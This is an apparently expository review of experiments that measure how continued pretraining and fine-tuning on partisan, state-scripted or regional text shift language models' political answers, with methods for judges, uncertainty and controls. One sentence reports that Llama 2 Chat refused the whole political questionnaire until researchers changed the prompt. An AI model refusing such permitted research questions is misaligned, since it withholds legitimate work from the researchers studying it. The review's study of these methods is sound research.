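A general tendency to agree is harder to spot because it can look like an ideology. On the Political Compass Test, agreeing moves the social score in the same direction for 31 of the 43 social statements. When Röttger and colleagues moved from multiple choice to free text, GPT-3.5 switched from agreement to disagreement on some statements, and 85% of the switches that affected its social score made it more libertarian. The model may have expressed different values in free text, but simply disagreeing more often would have produced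 much the same result.

Asking about each position and its opposite separates the two. Let *a* be the percentage of answers that agree with "immigration should be reduced" and *b* the percentage that agree with "immigration should be increased":

$$\text{opinion} = \frac{a-b}{2} \qquad \text{readiness to agree} = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Suppose that training raises *a* from 50 to 65 and *b* from 40 to 55. The opinion score stays at 5, and only the readiness to agree changes, from 45 to 60. Measured by the first statement alone, this would look like a 15-point shift against immigration. A placebo arm, trained on text without opinions on these questions, can show how much of such a change comes from training itself.

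### Checking an AI judge and correcting its errors

Few experimenters can afford to pay people to read every answer, so a language model usually classifies them. Researchers check the model's labels against human labels on a sample of the answers. In the 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4's labels matched the human ones on 99% of Mistral's responses and all of GPT-3.5's, in a sample of 200. The task was fairly easy, since labeling every response in the sample as disagreeing with the statement would have been right 79% of the time.

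Finer classes are harder to label accurately. For *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues had two people label 500 responses and tested 13 language models as judges. The best judge reached a macro F1 of 0.77. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and F1 combines the share of the judge's labels for a class that are correct with the share of the class's true members that the judge finds. Most of the errors were between "only" and "mostly", and merging those classes raised the score to 0.88. The judge almost never confused support with opposition, so it is better suited to measuring which side a model takes than how one-sided the model is.

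Validation samples are often small. Bhatia and colleagues report 92% agreement between two authors and GPT-4o on 100 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 96%. The two authors were also checking labels GPT-4o had already given, and people may accept a suggested label they would not have chosen themselves. The sample should also come from the experiment's own answers. Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare answers from GPT-3.5, using a different set of prompts, which gives only indirect evidence of how well GPT-4o judged the answers from Llama 2.

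A judge's average accuracy matters less than whether it makes the same errors in every arm. If it takes the formal style of official news for support, it will exaggerate the effect of training on official news. Egami and colleagues developed a correction for this kind of problem, which they call design-based supervised learning. The researcher picks answers at random for people to label, with known probabilities, and calculates:

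$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\right]$$

Here N is the number of answers, ŷᵢ is the judge's label for answer i (1 for support, 0 otherwise) and yᵢ is the human label. Rᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the answer and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that it was picked for human labelling. Each human label also represents answers that nobody checked, so on average the estimate equals the result people would get by labelling every answer, however inaccurate the judge is.

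Suppose each arm has 2,000 answers and people label a random 200 from each arm. The judge finds 60% support in one arm and 50% in the other. In the labelled samples, it overstates support by 6 points in the first arm and 1 point in the second. The corrected figures are 54% and 49%, which reduces the difference from 10 points to 5. If the judge mislabels a tenth of the answers, the correction adds a standard error of about 3 points to the difference, so 200 labels per arm would not be enough to establish a 5-point effect. A more accurate judge would reduce the number of human labels needed.

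### Uncertainty over prompts and over training runs

With 144 prompts and a win rate of 80%, the standard error from the choice of prompts is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{144}} \approx 0.033$$

The 95% interval is therefore about plus or minus 6.5 points. This calculation treats the prompts as independent draws from all the questions the researcher could have asked. If many prompts are near-copies of each other, the real uncertainty is larger. Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces the noise in that prompt's score but does not add new questions.

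Waight and colleagues give intervals of this kind. The intervals show how much one trained model's win rate might change with other prompts, but not how much it would change if the researchers retrained the model with another seed. A target effect is an average over training runs, so its interval needs to include both sources of variation.

Suppose that scores vary between runs of the same arm with a standard deviation of 5 points. This figure is an assumption for illustration. With R runs in each of two arms, the standard error of the difference is:

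$$5\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{R}}$$

That is about 7.1 points with one run per arm and 3.2 with five. The table adds the uncertainty from prompts. It assumes win rates near 80% and, to be cautious, independent prompt errors in the two arms. Using the same prompts in both arms usually makes the total uncertainty smaller.

| Runs per arm | Runs only | With 144 prompts | With 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
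| 1 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

With one run per arm, adding prompts cannot bring the standard error below 7.1 points. The researcher also cannot estimate the variation between runs, because that takes at least two runs of the same arm. Five runs per arm still give only a rough estimate, and allowing for that, the difference would have to exceed about 7 points before variation between runs became an unlikely explanation.

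Some forms of repetition don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Feng and colleagues used ten seeds with GPT-2 to repeat the generation of answers, not the training. Waight and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training documents, but copies from the same run share its training history. They also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, which tests whether the finding extends to another model rather than how much Llama 2's results vary between runs.

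Measurements of run-to-run variation differ widely, and few concern political opinions. Itzhak and colleagues measured cognitive biases and found that some were near zero with one fine-tuning seed and much higher with another. Averages over their three seeds nevertheless correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variance of accuracy over five seeds ranged from 0.07 to 18.22 depending on the task (standard deviations of 0.3 to 4.3 points). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed of its LoRA training and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

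Variation between runs can also be very small. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured bias from a model's internal activations and found a standard deviation of 0.003 over three fine-tuning seeds. The written answers might still have varied more, since a small internal difference can change which option a model picks. An assumed 5 points is therefore on the high side of the accuracy results but not implausible for opinions. A pilot with several runs of one arm would give a better figure before the researcher decides how many runs to do.

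To combine both kinds of uncertainty in one interval, a researcher can resample runs and prompts together. The MultiBERTs project, which trained the masked language model BERT 25 times with different seeds, introduced a procedure of this kind:

1. Draw runs at random from each arm, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original arm.
2. Draw prompts in the same way, using the same selection for both arms.
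3. Calculate the difference between the arms from the selected runs and prompts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The procedure works poorly with very few runs. With five runs per arm, it understates the standard error due to variation between runs by about a tenth, and with three by nearly a fifth. With a single run per arm, every draw selects the same run, so the interval reflects only the variation between prompts.

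## Continued pretraining on left-leaning and right-leaning text

The first experiments of this kind, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are tiny by current standards. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. The researchers inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. Each model then wrote 1,000 continuations of prompts such as "Joe Biden is the", and a classifier rated their sentiment. For each of 30 public figures and social groups, the researchers checked whether the model that wrote more favourably had been trained on tweets from the party whose supporters gave the higher rating in a national survey. With the best prompt, this was true for 97% of them.

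A much simpler method, averaging the sentiment of the real tweets that mention a person's surname, got 28 right. Between 65% and 70% of the tweets the models generated from the best prompt were copies of tweets in the training data. The score records only which model was more favourable, not how far either had moved.

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, did something similar with online news, television and radio. Their models predicted survey answers about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, and were more accurate for people who follow the media closely. Both studies used models to learn about an audience. Feng and colleagues instead studied how partisan text affects the model itself, by measuring its political position before and after training.

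### Two models and six corpora

Before training anything, Feng and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to 14 existing models. BERT and its relatives scored as more authoritarian than the GPT models, and the researchers suggested this was because the older models had learned from books and the newer ones from more liberal web text. But the two families also differ in architecture, size and, for the later GPT models, human feedback. For the training experiment, they started from RoBERTa and GPT-2 and assembled left, centre and right corpora from both news and Reddit, six in all. They divided an existing collection of news articles using ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political leaning. For Reddit, they used published lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums, and for the centre they used forums that are not about politics. They then removed posts and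 articles that a classifier flagged as hateful, to test whether text without hate speech is enough to shift a model's political leaning.

The experiment continued each model's pretraining on one corpus at a time, for up to 20 passes, and then repeated the test. The test has two scales, one from left (−10) to right (10) and the other from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (10).

### How far the scores moved

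The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Most of the shifts were small. The exception was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

For RoBERTa, Feng and colleagues report these average changes:

| Source of text | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

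They attribute the pattern to subject matter, since Reddit users argue about social issues while newspapers often cover the economy. The 1.60 is puzzling, though, because one of RoBERTa's three Reddit arms moved by 6 points. Even if the other two had not moved, the average size of the shifts would be 2. Either opposite shifts cancelled out in the average, or the average includes other training runs. If they cancelled, 1.60 measures the movement that the Reddit arms had in common and is little evidence of how they responded to slant.

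Feng and colleagues also split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, and trained separate models on the earlier and later parts. The models trained on later text were usually further from the centre, which they interpreted as a sign of growing polarisation. However, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 showed a similar pattern with right-leaning news. They speculate that the models had picked up anti-establishment feeling on the right.

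The amount of text is another possible explanation, at least for Reddit:

| Reddit corpus | Posts (millions) | Average tokens per post | Total tokens (millions) | Posts before 20 January 2017 | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | 44.5 | 35 | 237,525 | 558,125 |
| Centre | 0.95 | 34.7 | 33 | 417,454 | 534,698 |
| Right | 0.93 | 50.4 | 47 | 374,673 | 558,400 |

The later left-leaning corpus has 2.3 times as many posts as the earlier one, so with the same number of passes, a model would train on it for more than twice as long. Equal samples from each period would have removed this confound.

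### Whether the shifts exceed the noise

Changing a few answers would produce shifts about as large as most of these. Under the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues recovered, changing one answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" moves the economic score by about 1.1 points on average, which is more than the economic changes of 0.61 and 0.90. The same change on a social question moves the social score by about half a point.

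Feng and colleagues checked their measurements by varying the prompt and paraphrasing the statements, and found the models' positions moderately stable. Three annotators also read 110 generated responses. Thirty of these took no clear position, and the detector that scored GPT-2's answers agreed with the annotators on 97% of the other 80. These checks don't show how much the results vary between training runs, because Feng and colleagues trained only one copy for each combination of corpus and starting model.

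The consistent direction of the shifts is better evidence than the size of any one shift. Two models, four partisan corpora and two axes give 16 shifts, and by chance alone about half would go in the opposite direction from the one expected. The comparison should be between the versions of each model trained on left-leaning and right-leaning text, because all of a model's shifts are measured from the same starting score and share any error in it.

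Random answers are unlikely to explain RoBERTa's 6-point move, because two models that answered at random would typically differ by about 1.7 points on the social axis. But a change in how readily the model agrees could explain it. Agreeing with most of the statements pushes the social score toward authoritarian, so a model that went from strongly agreeing with everything to strongly disagreeing with everything would move 8.7 points in the libertarian direction. RoBERTa's scores before and after are almost mirror images, as they would be if it had mostly agreed at first and mostly disagreed later. It filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and training on posts from a forum where people argue might well make "disagree" a more likely word there. Paraphrasing the statements would not reveal this, because agreeing with a paraphrase moves the score in the same direction, but scoring the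 libertarian and authoritarian statements separately would.

### What the centre arms allow, and what else differed

Comparisons with the centre arms can separate the effect of slant from the effect of more training. The news centre arm is a reasonable control because all three news arms consist of journalism. The Reddit centre arm is closer to a placebo, because its posts come from forums about subjects other than politics. A gap between it and the left-leaning Reddit arm could therefore come from the slant or from political argument in general. Feng and colleagues mainly discuss changes from the starting model, not differences from the centre arms.

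The left-leaning and right-leaning corpora also differ in more than ideology, because different people wrote them, about different subjects and in different styles. The researchers describe the six corpora as approximately the same size, but the right-leaning Reddit corpus contains about a third more tokens than the left-leaning one, because it has more posts and longer ones. The hate-speech filter may have added another difference. It was a version of RoBERTa, and the second half of the study found that such classifiers catch different kinds of hate depending on the political text they were trained on. If the filter removed more from one side, or the most extreme posts from one side only, the remaining corpora are not equally partisan.

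The finding that the choice of corpus affected the models still holds, and ideology is the most obvious explanation for the direction of the shifts. A comparison using articles on the same topics would help test that explanation, and later experimenters included such comparisons.

The contrast is also far stronger than in ordinary pretraining. Left-leaning documents made up 3% to 4.5% of the four pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues sampled, and right-leaning documents made up 1.4% to 2.2%. Training on a corpus drawn from only one side tests whether slanted text can shift a model at all.

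### Effects on hate-speech and misinformation detection

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and false news. Performance on these tasks is a second measure of the partisan text's effect, and it does not depend on the Political Compass Test. The scores below show how well each version detected hate speech aimed at different groups.

| Text for continued pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
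|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

The left-leaning versions did better on hate aimed at minorities, and the right-leaning ones did better on hate aimed at white people. The researchers say the right-leaning versions also did better on hate aimed at men, but one of the two had the best score and the other had the worst. They differ by 3.2 points, which is more than any gap between left and right in the table, so something besides ideology must be affecting these scores.

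When detecting false news, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy, averaged over true and false items, was 88.8% for the original RoBERTa and 86.5% and 86.0% for the versions trained on right-leaning news and Reddit. The left-leaning versions lost less, at 88.6% and 87.8%. The losses of the right-leaning versions were statistically significant, but each version again comes from a single run of continued pretraining.

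They also combined the partisan versions into one detector, which scored 90.9% on false news, against 88.6% for the best single version. They attribute the gain to the variety of political perspectives. Combining several models usually improves accuracy anyway, so the fair comparison would be with a group of models all trained on the same corpus with different seeds.

### Why most shifts were small

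Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's initial bias is hard to alter, and suggested that their corpora were too small or the training too short. They tested this by training RoBERTa on more text and for more passes. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed but never came close to 10 or −10. This result counts against their explanation, but it relieved them because they had feared anyone could make a hyperpartisan model this way.

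Perhaps the models had moved about as far as the text could move them. A social score of 10 requires the strongest authoritarian answer to every statement, and few conservatives would answer that way. If a model learns to answer as the writers of its corpus would, its score should settle near theirs, and more training on similar text should not push it further.

Disagreement within a corpus would limit its effect on a model in the same way. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, fine-tuned a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on speeches from each of five groups in the European Parliament. They compared the copies' answers to a 22-statement questionnaire with the parties' positions. The answers from the Greens and far-right copies matched their parties well. Those from the copy for the centre-right European People's Party did not, although that group had supplied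 the most speeches, 25,455 in the full collection against 6,398 for the Greens. Chalkidis and Brandl suspect that speeches from parties with a wide range of opinions contain no consistent position for a model to learn. A left-leaning news corpus probably has the same problem, because it includes many outlets and quotes many opponents.

The test may also have understated the effect. Some of its statements are about topics, such as astrology and abstract art, that rarely come up in political news. The cut-offs that sorted RoBERTa's probabilities into four answers may have hidden some changes.

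These explanations make different predictions, but the experiment's results don't show which is correct. To test whether the text had shifted the models' scores as far as it could, an experimenter could ask people to answer the questionnaire as a typical writer in each corpus would, then check whether the models' scores level off at the same values.

### Experiments with newer models

Few researchers have continued the pretraining of a current generative model on left-leaning and right-leaning text and then measured its opinions. Most later work starts from a chat model and formats the political text as instructions or questions. Chalkidis and Brandl, for example, put "What is your opinion on" and the debate's title before each speech. They did not train a copy of the model on neutral speeches, so their experiment compares parties with one another but cannot isolate the effect of training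 on parliamentary language. Llama 2 Chat refused to answer any of the questionnaire until they changed its prompt, and the trained copies often gave reasons that contradicted the options they chose.

*Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reused the tweets from *CommunityLM* to train one Llama 2 chat model, naming the political side in each instruction. Because one model learned both sides, there are no separate left-leaning and right-leaning models to compare. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reports that modest amounts of politically aligned data are enough to steer a model to a chosen part of the political spectrum. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining.

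The closest recent counterpart is *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, then did the same with Qwen3-32B. Each copy debated the statements of the Political Compass Test with simulated users over five turns, and other language models judged whether it accepted the user's argument.

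After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted arguments from left-wing users 13.1 percentage points more often than arguments from right-wing users. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted them 1.2 points less often. For the larger model, the gap in favour of left-wing users was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. The original Qwen3-8B also favoured left-wing users, so most of the difference seems to come from training on Grokipedia. That would make sense if Qwen3 had already seen much of Wikipedia in pretraining.

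These large effects suggest that the small shifts found in 2023 do not reflect a general resistance to political text. They cannot be compared directly with RoBERTa's scores, because they measure receptiveness to a user's argument rather than the model's own position. The 95% interval for the smaller model's shift, from 11.9 to 16.9 points, reflects variation between questions but not between training runs.

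Using the same articles in both arms removes most differences in topic, but the corpora still differ in other ways. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites findings that Grokipedia's articles are much longer and more poorly sourced, and that the two encyclopedias diverge most on political subjects. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that Grokipedia shifts the biographies of Republican politicians to the right but on average does not shift those of Democrats. Grokipedia was also written by a language model, whereas people wrote most of Wikipedia. A third arm, in which a language model rewrites the Wikipedia articles at Grokipedia's length without changing their slant, would show how much of the 14-point shift comes from political slant.

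## Continued pretraining on state-controlled and regional text

Chinese newspapers regularly print articles scripted by the central government alongside their own reporting, which is subject to state control but not written by the government. Researchers can therefore compare two kinds of text from the same newspapers, which match more closely than text from left-leaning and right-leaning forums. In the third of six studies published together in *Nature* in 2026, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on scripted articles, other newspaper articles or general Chinese web text, and compared how favourably the resulting models described the Chinese government. In the other five studies, they looked for signs of the same influence in web data and commercial models.

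### How the researchers matched the texts

The researchers chose the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had trained on very little Chinese but could still write it. Its pretraining data probably contained almost no Chinese state media, so the articles would be largely new to it.

The news came from about a million articles that 46 official and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had predicted which articles the government had scripted, and 5.6% of the million were in that group. The researchers paired each scripted article with a non-scripted one that was published in the same year and had a similar length and the same main topics. To identify the main topics, they used a topic model, a statistical method that estimates how much of a text concerns each of a set of topics. They merged the model's 110 topics into broader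 ones and counted a broader topic as a main topic if it made up more than a fifth of the article.

They found no partner for 6,034 scripted articles (12.7%) and dropped them, which left 41,517 articles in each of the two news arms. Narrower topics would have made the articles in each pair more alike but left more articles without a partner. With topics as broad as "local politics" or "business and finance", the two articles in a pair can be about different events. Dropping the unpaired articles also limits the result to scripted news that has a non-scripted counterpart. If the government supplies all the coverage of some subjects, the most distinctive scripted articles may be missing.

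The third arm used Chinese pages from CulturaX, a public collection of cleaned web text. The researchers removed every page whose wording overlapped noticeably with known state texts, then sampled from the rest, matching pages to the scripted articles on length only.

Each model trained for 1,000 steps on 64 examples per step, with up to 512 tokens per example, or at most 33 million tokens in total. The 64,000 examples outnumber the 41,517 articles, so the training must have split long articles, repeated some, or both. The researchers put the two news arms in the same order of topic, year and length, so copies of the scripted and non-scripted models saved at the same step had seen about the same mix of subjects. They also kept the learning rate constant so that a falling rate would not make later examples count for less.

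They used LoRA with a rank of 32, so the thin matrices it adds are 32 numbers wide, and saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. They then ran the same SFT on the original Llama 2 and the ten copies from each arm, using 6,706 instructions with answers, nearly all in English. After SFT, GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of the original model.

### How the answers changed

All three kinds of text made the answers to Chinese prompts more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. The first saved copy of the model trained on scripted news had seen 6,400 examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, and its win rate was already almost 80% on the 144 prompts about China. There is no earlier copy, so the experiment doesn't show how much less news would have been enough.

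Training changed some answers substantially. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text both answered yes. The model trained on non-scripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the model trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. But individual answers can go against the models' average ranking. In another published example, when asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on web text gave an entirely positive answer and wrongly described a multi-party system, while the one trained on non-scripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval.

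The researchers asked the same kinds of question about Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, 828 prompts in all. The answers about these countries changed much less than those about China, which helps to rule out the possibility that the model had merely learned to say yes or had become more positive about every government. "Yes" is the favourable answer to about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions about China, such as whether its judicial institutions are trustworthy, so a model that had learned to say yes would have given more favourable answers to them. But the questions about Germany use the same templates, so its answers about Germany would have become more favourable too.

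### What each comparison isolates

The three arms and the original model allow comparisons that answer different questions.

| Comparison | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text with the original model | Starting weights, SFT | Any further training, practice in Chinese, opinions on the Chinese web |
| Non-scripted news with web text | Number of examples, length of documents | Genre, subjects, dates, degree of state control |
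| Scripted with non-scripted news | Pool of newspapers, year, length, broad topics | Government authorship, plus any remaining differences in subject and style |

The web-text arm shows why the original model is a poor control on its own. Further training on almost any Chinese text would make Llama 2 more fluent in Chinese, and GPT-4o might judge fuller, more fluent answers to be more positive. Chinese web pages may also favour the government even after filtering, because censorship removes criticism as well as adding praise. Without this arm, the researchers would have had to attribute all of the 80% to the news.

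The gap between non-scripted news and web text can't be attributed to state control, because the two differ in too many other ways. Newspapers write about the government far more often than the average web page does, so the model in the news arm was trained on much more text about the subject of the test, whatever its slant.

The comparison between scripted and non-scripted news is the best controlled in the experiment, and its result is the most informative. Waight and colleagues conclude from it that scripted news has a different effect from other Chinese news about similar events. An algorithm labeled the articles as scripted or non-scripted, so some are probably in the wrong group, which would make the measured difference smaller than the true one. The state also controls the newspapers that wrote the non-scripted articles, so the difference measures only what changes when the government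 writes the article itself. Estimating the whole effect of state control would require Chinese-language news from outside the state's reach, such as news from Taiwan, which would be harder to match because its vocabulary and subjects would differ.

The published win rates compare each trained model only with the original model. Since win rates don't measure the size of a difference, they can hide how much two trained models differ. An experimenter who mainly wants to compare scripted with non-scripted news should have the judge compare those two models directly. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate whether each answer, taken by itself, reflected positively on China. Scripted news raised favourability more than the other texts did on this measure too.

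### The language of the question and of the instructions

The researchers also gave the scripted-news models the China prompts in other languages. Apart from simplified Chinese, in which the articles were written, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. It was weaker in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also became more favourable, but less so than Chinese ones.

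Waight and colleagues attribute the ranking to shared tokens. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Japanese and simplified Chinese use the same two characters for "China". If training changes what the model predicts after those characters, the change should carry over to a Japanese question that contains them. This explanation fits the ranking, but the experiment did not vary token overlap separately from other similarities between the languages.

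The definition of the target effect should therefore include the prompt language. An experimenter who trained a model on Chinese text and tested it only in English would find a smaller effect than in Chinese, and might conclude that the text hardly mattered. Testing in both languages gives an effect for each, and the difference between them is the interaction between training text and prompt language.

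The language of the SFT data also matters. When the researchers used GPT-4o to translate the instructions into Chinese and repeated the SFT, the gap between the further-trained models and the original shrank for all three kinds of text. The translation barely changed the content of the instructions, so their language is the likely cause. Perhaps SFT in Chinese overwrites more of what the model has just learned from Chinese text than SFT in English does. But the original model was also fine-tuned on the Chinese instructions. If that made its answers more favourable, the win rates would fall even if the further-trained models had lost nothing. Rating the answers of these models on the absolute scale would separate the two explanations.

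The win rate of almost 80% was measured after instruction tuning that was nearly all in English. Developers usually tune commercial models on instructions in many languages, so the effect of the continued pretraining may be smaller in those models.

### How much the result could vary

The published 95% intervals leave out variation between training runs, and they may also understate the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The researchers made 84 of the 144 prompts by inserting twelve Chinese institutions into seven templates, and some of the institutions are nearly the same, such as "legal system" and "legal institutions". Another 45 prompts combine nine templates with five leaders, and a model that changes its answer about one leader will often change it about the others. If the 144 prompts held only as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval around 80% would widen from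 about ±6.5 points to about ±11.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a LoRA rank of 8 and with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They report largely unchanged results for the lower rank and the same substantive conclusions for the other model. Both repetitions needed new training runs, so they provide some evidence, though limited, that the original result was not due to a lucky seed. If scripted and non-scripted news did not really differ in effect, scripted news would still come out ahead in the main experiment and both repetitions one time in eight. The probability of it coming out ahead in all of five pairs of runs would be one in 32.

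All these runs also used the same articles, so they don't show whether the gap would be larger or smaller with another sample of scripted articles and partners. Since the researchers had 41,517 pairs and the effect appeared within 6,400 examples, they could have split the pairs into several separate samples and trained a model on each. The differences between those models would then reflect both the seed and the choice of articles.

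The researchers did not correct the training experiment's results for the AI judge's errors. They did correct for them in their audit of commercial models, where the results changed little.

### The other five studies

The experiment shows that state-scripted text can shift an open model, but not whether it has shifted the models people use. Waight and colleagues investigated that question in several ways. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, they found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with scripted news or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. They also gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of state texts. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word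 for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

Two further studies compared answers to the same question in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated both answers into one language so that the judges could not tell which language each answer was originally in. In the study of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. With an AI judge, the figures for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party showed the same pattern.

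The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. The less media freedom a country had, the more favourably the models answered questions about its government in its own language compared with English. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in those languages instead, so a generally warmer tone in certain languages does not explain it.

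The six studies are persuasive together because each supplies evidence the others lack. The counts of matched documents show that developers who train on the Chinese web will include state-scripted text. The training experiment shows that this text can make answers more favourable, especially in Chinese, and the audits find the same difference between languages in commercial models. However, the studies don't measure how large the effect is in any commercial model.

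The training experiment is a reason for caution about the audits, because ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama 2 more favourable to the government. A commercial model could therefore favour China when answering in Chinese even if its developer had removed every scripted article. The 75.3% reflects the influence of state media, other Chinese text, and possibly differences in how the developer tuned the model in each language. The researchers acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations and that the comparison across countries is a correlation. They base their conclusion on how well the studies fit together. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, adds in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the findings are not evidence that AI companies meant to please these governments.

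The researchers have since used newer models to repeat the memorisation study, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study, but not the training experiment.

### How much state media other languages contain

State media may have more influence in some other languages than in Chinese. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another large public collection of web text, for pages from state-owned or state-funded news outlets. These pages make up 17.8% of the Uyghur text, 7.8% of the Belarusian, 5.3% of the Arabic and 1.0% of the Russian, but only 0.2% of the Chinese.

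The figure for Chinese is far lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX, but the two counts measure different things. Li and colleagues identified pages by their web address, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for copied wording on any site and found that only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Twelve percent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, which is close to Li and colleagues' figure. Removing state media from a corpus by blocking the outlets' addresses would probably leave most of the copied text in place.

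The new collection contains 118 million articles, with each outlet labeled by how much control the state has over it. Some state media are editorially independent. In Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, state media supply 7.7% of the text, all of it from independent broadcasters. In Serbian written in Latin script, state media supply a similar share, 7.0%, but over 95% of that state-media text comes from controlled outlets. With these labels, a researcher could train one model on controlled outlets and another on independent public broadcasters in the same language, matching the articles on topic and date as in the Chinese experiment.

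Li and colleagues gave models state media articles to read while answering questions about territorial disputes, and the answers shifted toward the claims of the country the articles came from. They did not train any models, so it remains open whether training on the same articles would have a lasting effect.

### Regional text and cultural values

The same method could test whether text from a region gives a model that region's moral and social values. A researcher could continue pretraining one model on Egyptian newspapers and another on Mexican newspapers, for example, then compare the models' answers with those Egyptians and Mexicans gave in the World Values Survey. This survey asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, trust, migration and politics. A short search found very little work of this kind, and none as carefully matched as the Chinese experiment.

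The closest study is *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), which traces how a language model's cultural values shift during fine-tuning. Its test has 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences based on questions from the survey's 2017–2020 wave, and it would also suit an experiment on national corpora. The test leaves out two of the survey's 13 categories, economic values and an index of postmaterialism, because their questions were hard to convert to this format.

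When researchers compare national corpora, language and content usually change together. To separate them, an experimenter could use four arms:

| | Egyptian news | American news |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Original articles | Translated articles |
| English | Translated articles | Original articles |

Comparing the two arms in a row gives the effect of content in one language, and comparing the two in a column gives the effect of language for the same content. Translation may change the style of the text and so affect the answers. Each row and each column contains one translated arm. If translation in either direction shifts scores by the same amount, the shift cancels when the experimenter averages the effect of content over the two languages, or the effect of language over the two kinds of news. The shift does not cancel in the interaction between content and language, which would need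 a further check, for example with original articles translated into another language and back.

A model whose answers become less certain will move closer to the survey answers of almost every country, because people's answers are spread across the options. The score should therefore measure how much closer the model moves to Egyptian respondents than to respondents from other countries. The Chinese experiment suggests asking the questions in both Arabic and English, since an effect that is clear in one language may be faint in the other.

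Training a model on Egyptian news might not bring its opinions much closer to those of the Egyptian public, even in a well-run experiment. Journalists are not a representative sample of the population, and where the state controls the press, newspapers may print opinions that many of their readers don't share. If the model's answers move only slightly toward the public's survey answers, the text may have had little effect, or the model may have adopted the newspapers' opinions instead. Comparing the model's answers with the newspapers' opinions as well would help distinguish these cases.

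## Fine-tuning one base model on different instruction and preference datasets

Waight and colleagues gave every arm of the Chinese experiment the same SFT, so that differences in the answers would come from the news articles. Other researchers instead start every arm from the same base model, vary the SFT or preference data, and measure how the answers differ. A developer who builds a chat model on someone else's base model also has to choose which SFT or preference data to use, with the pretraining text already fixed.

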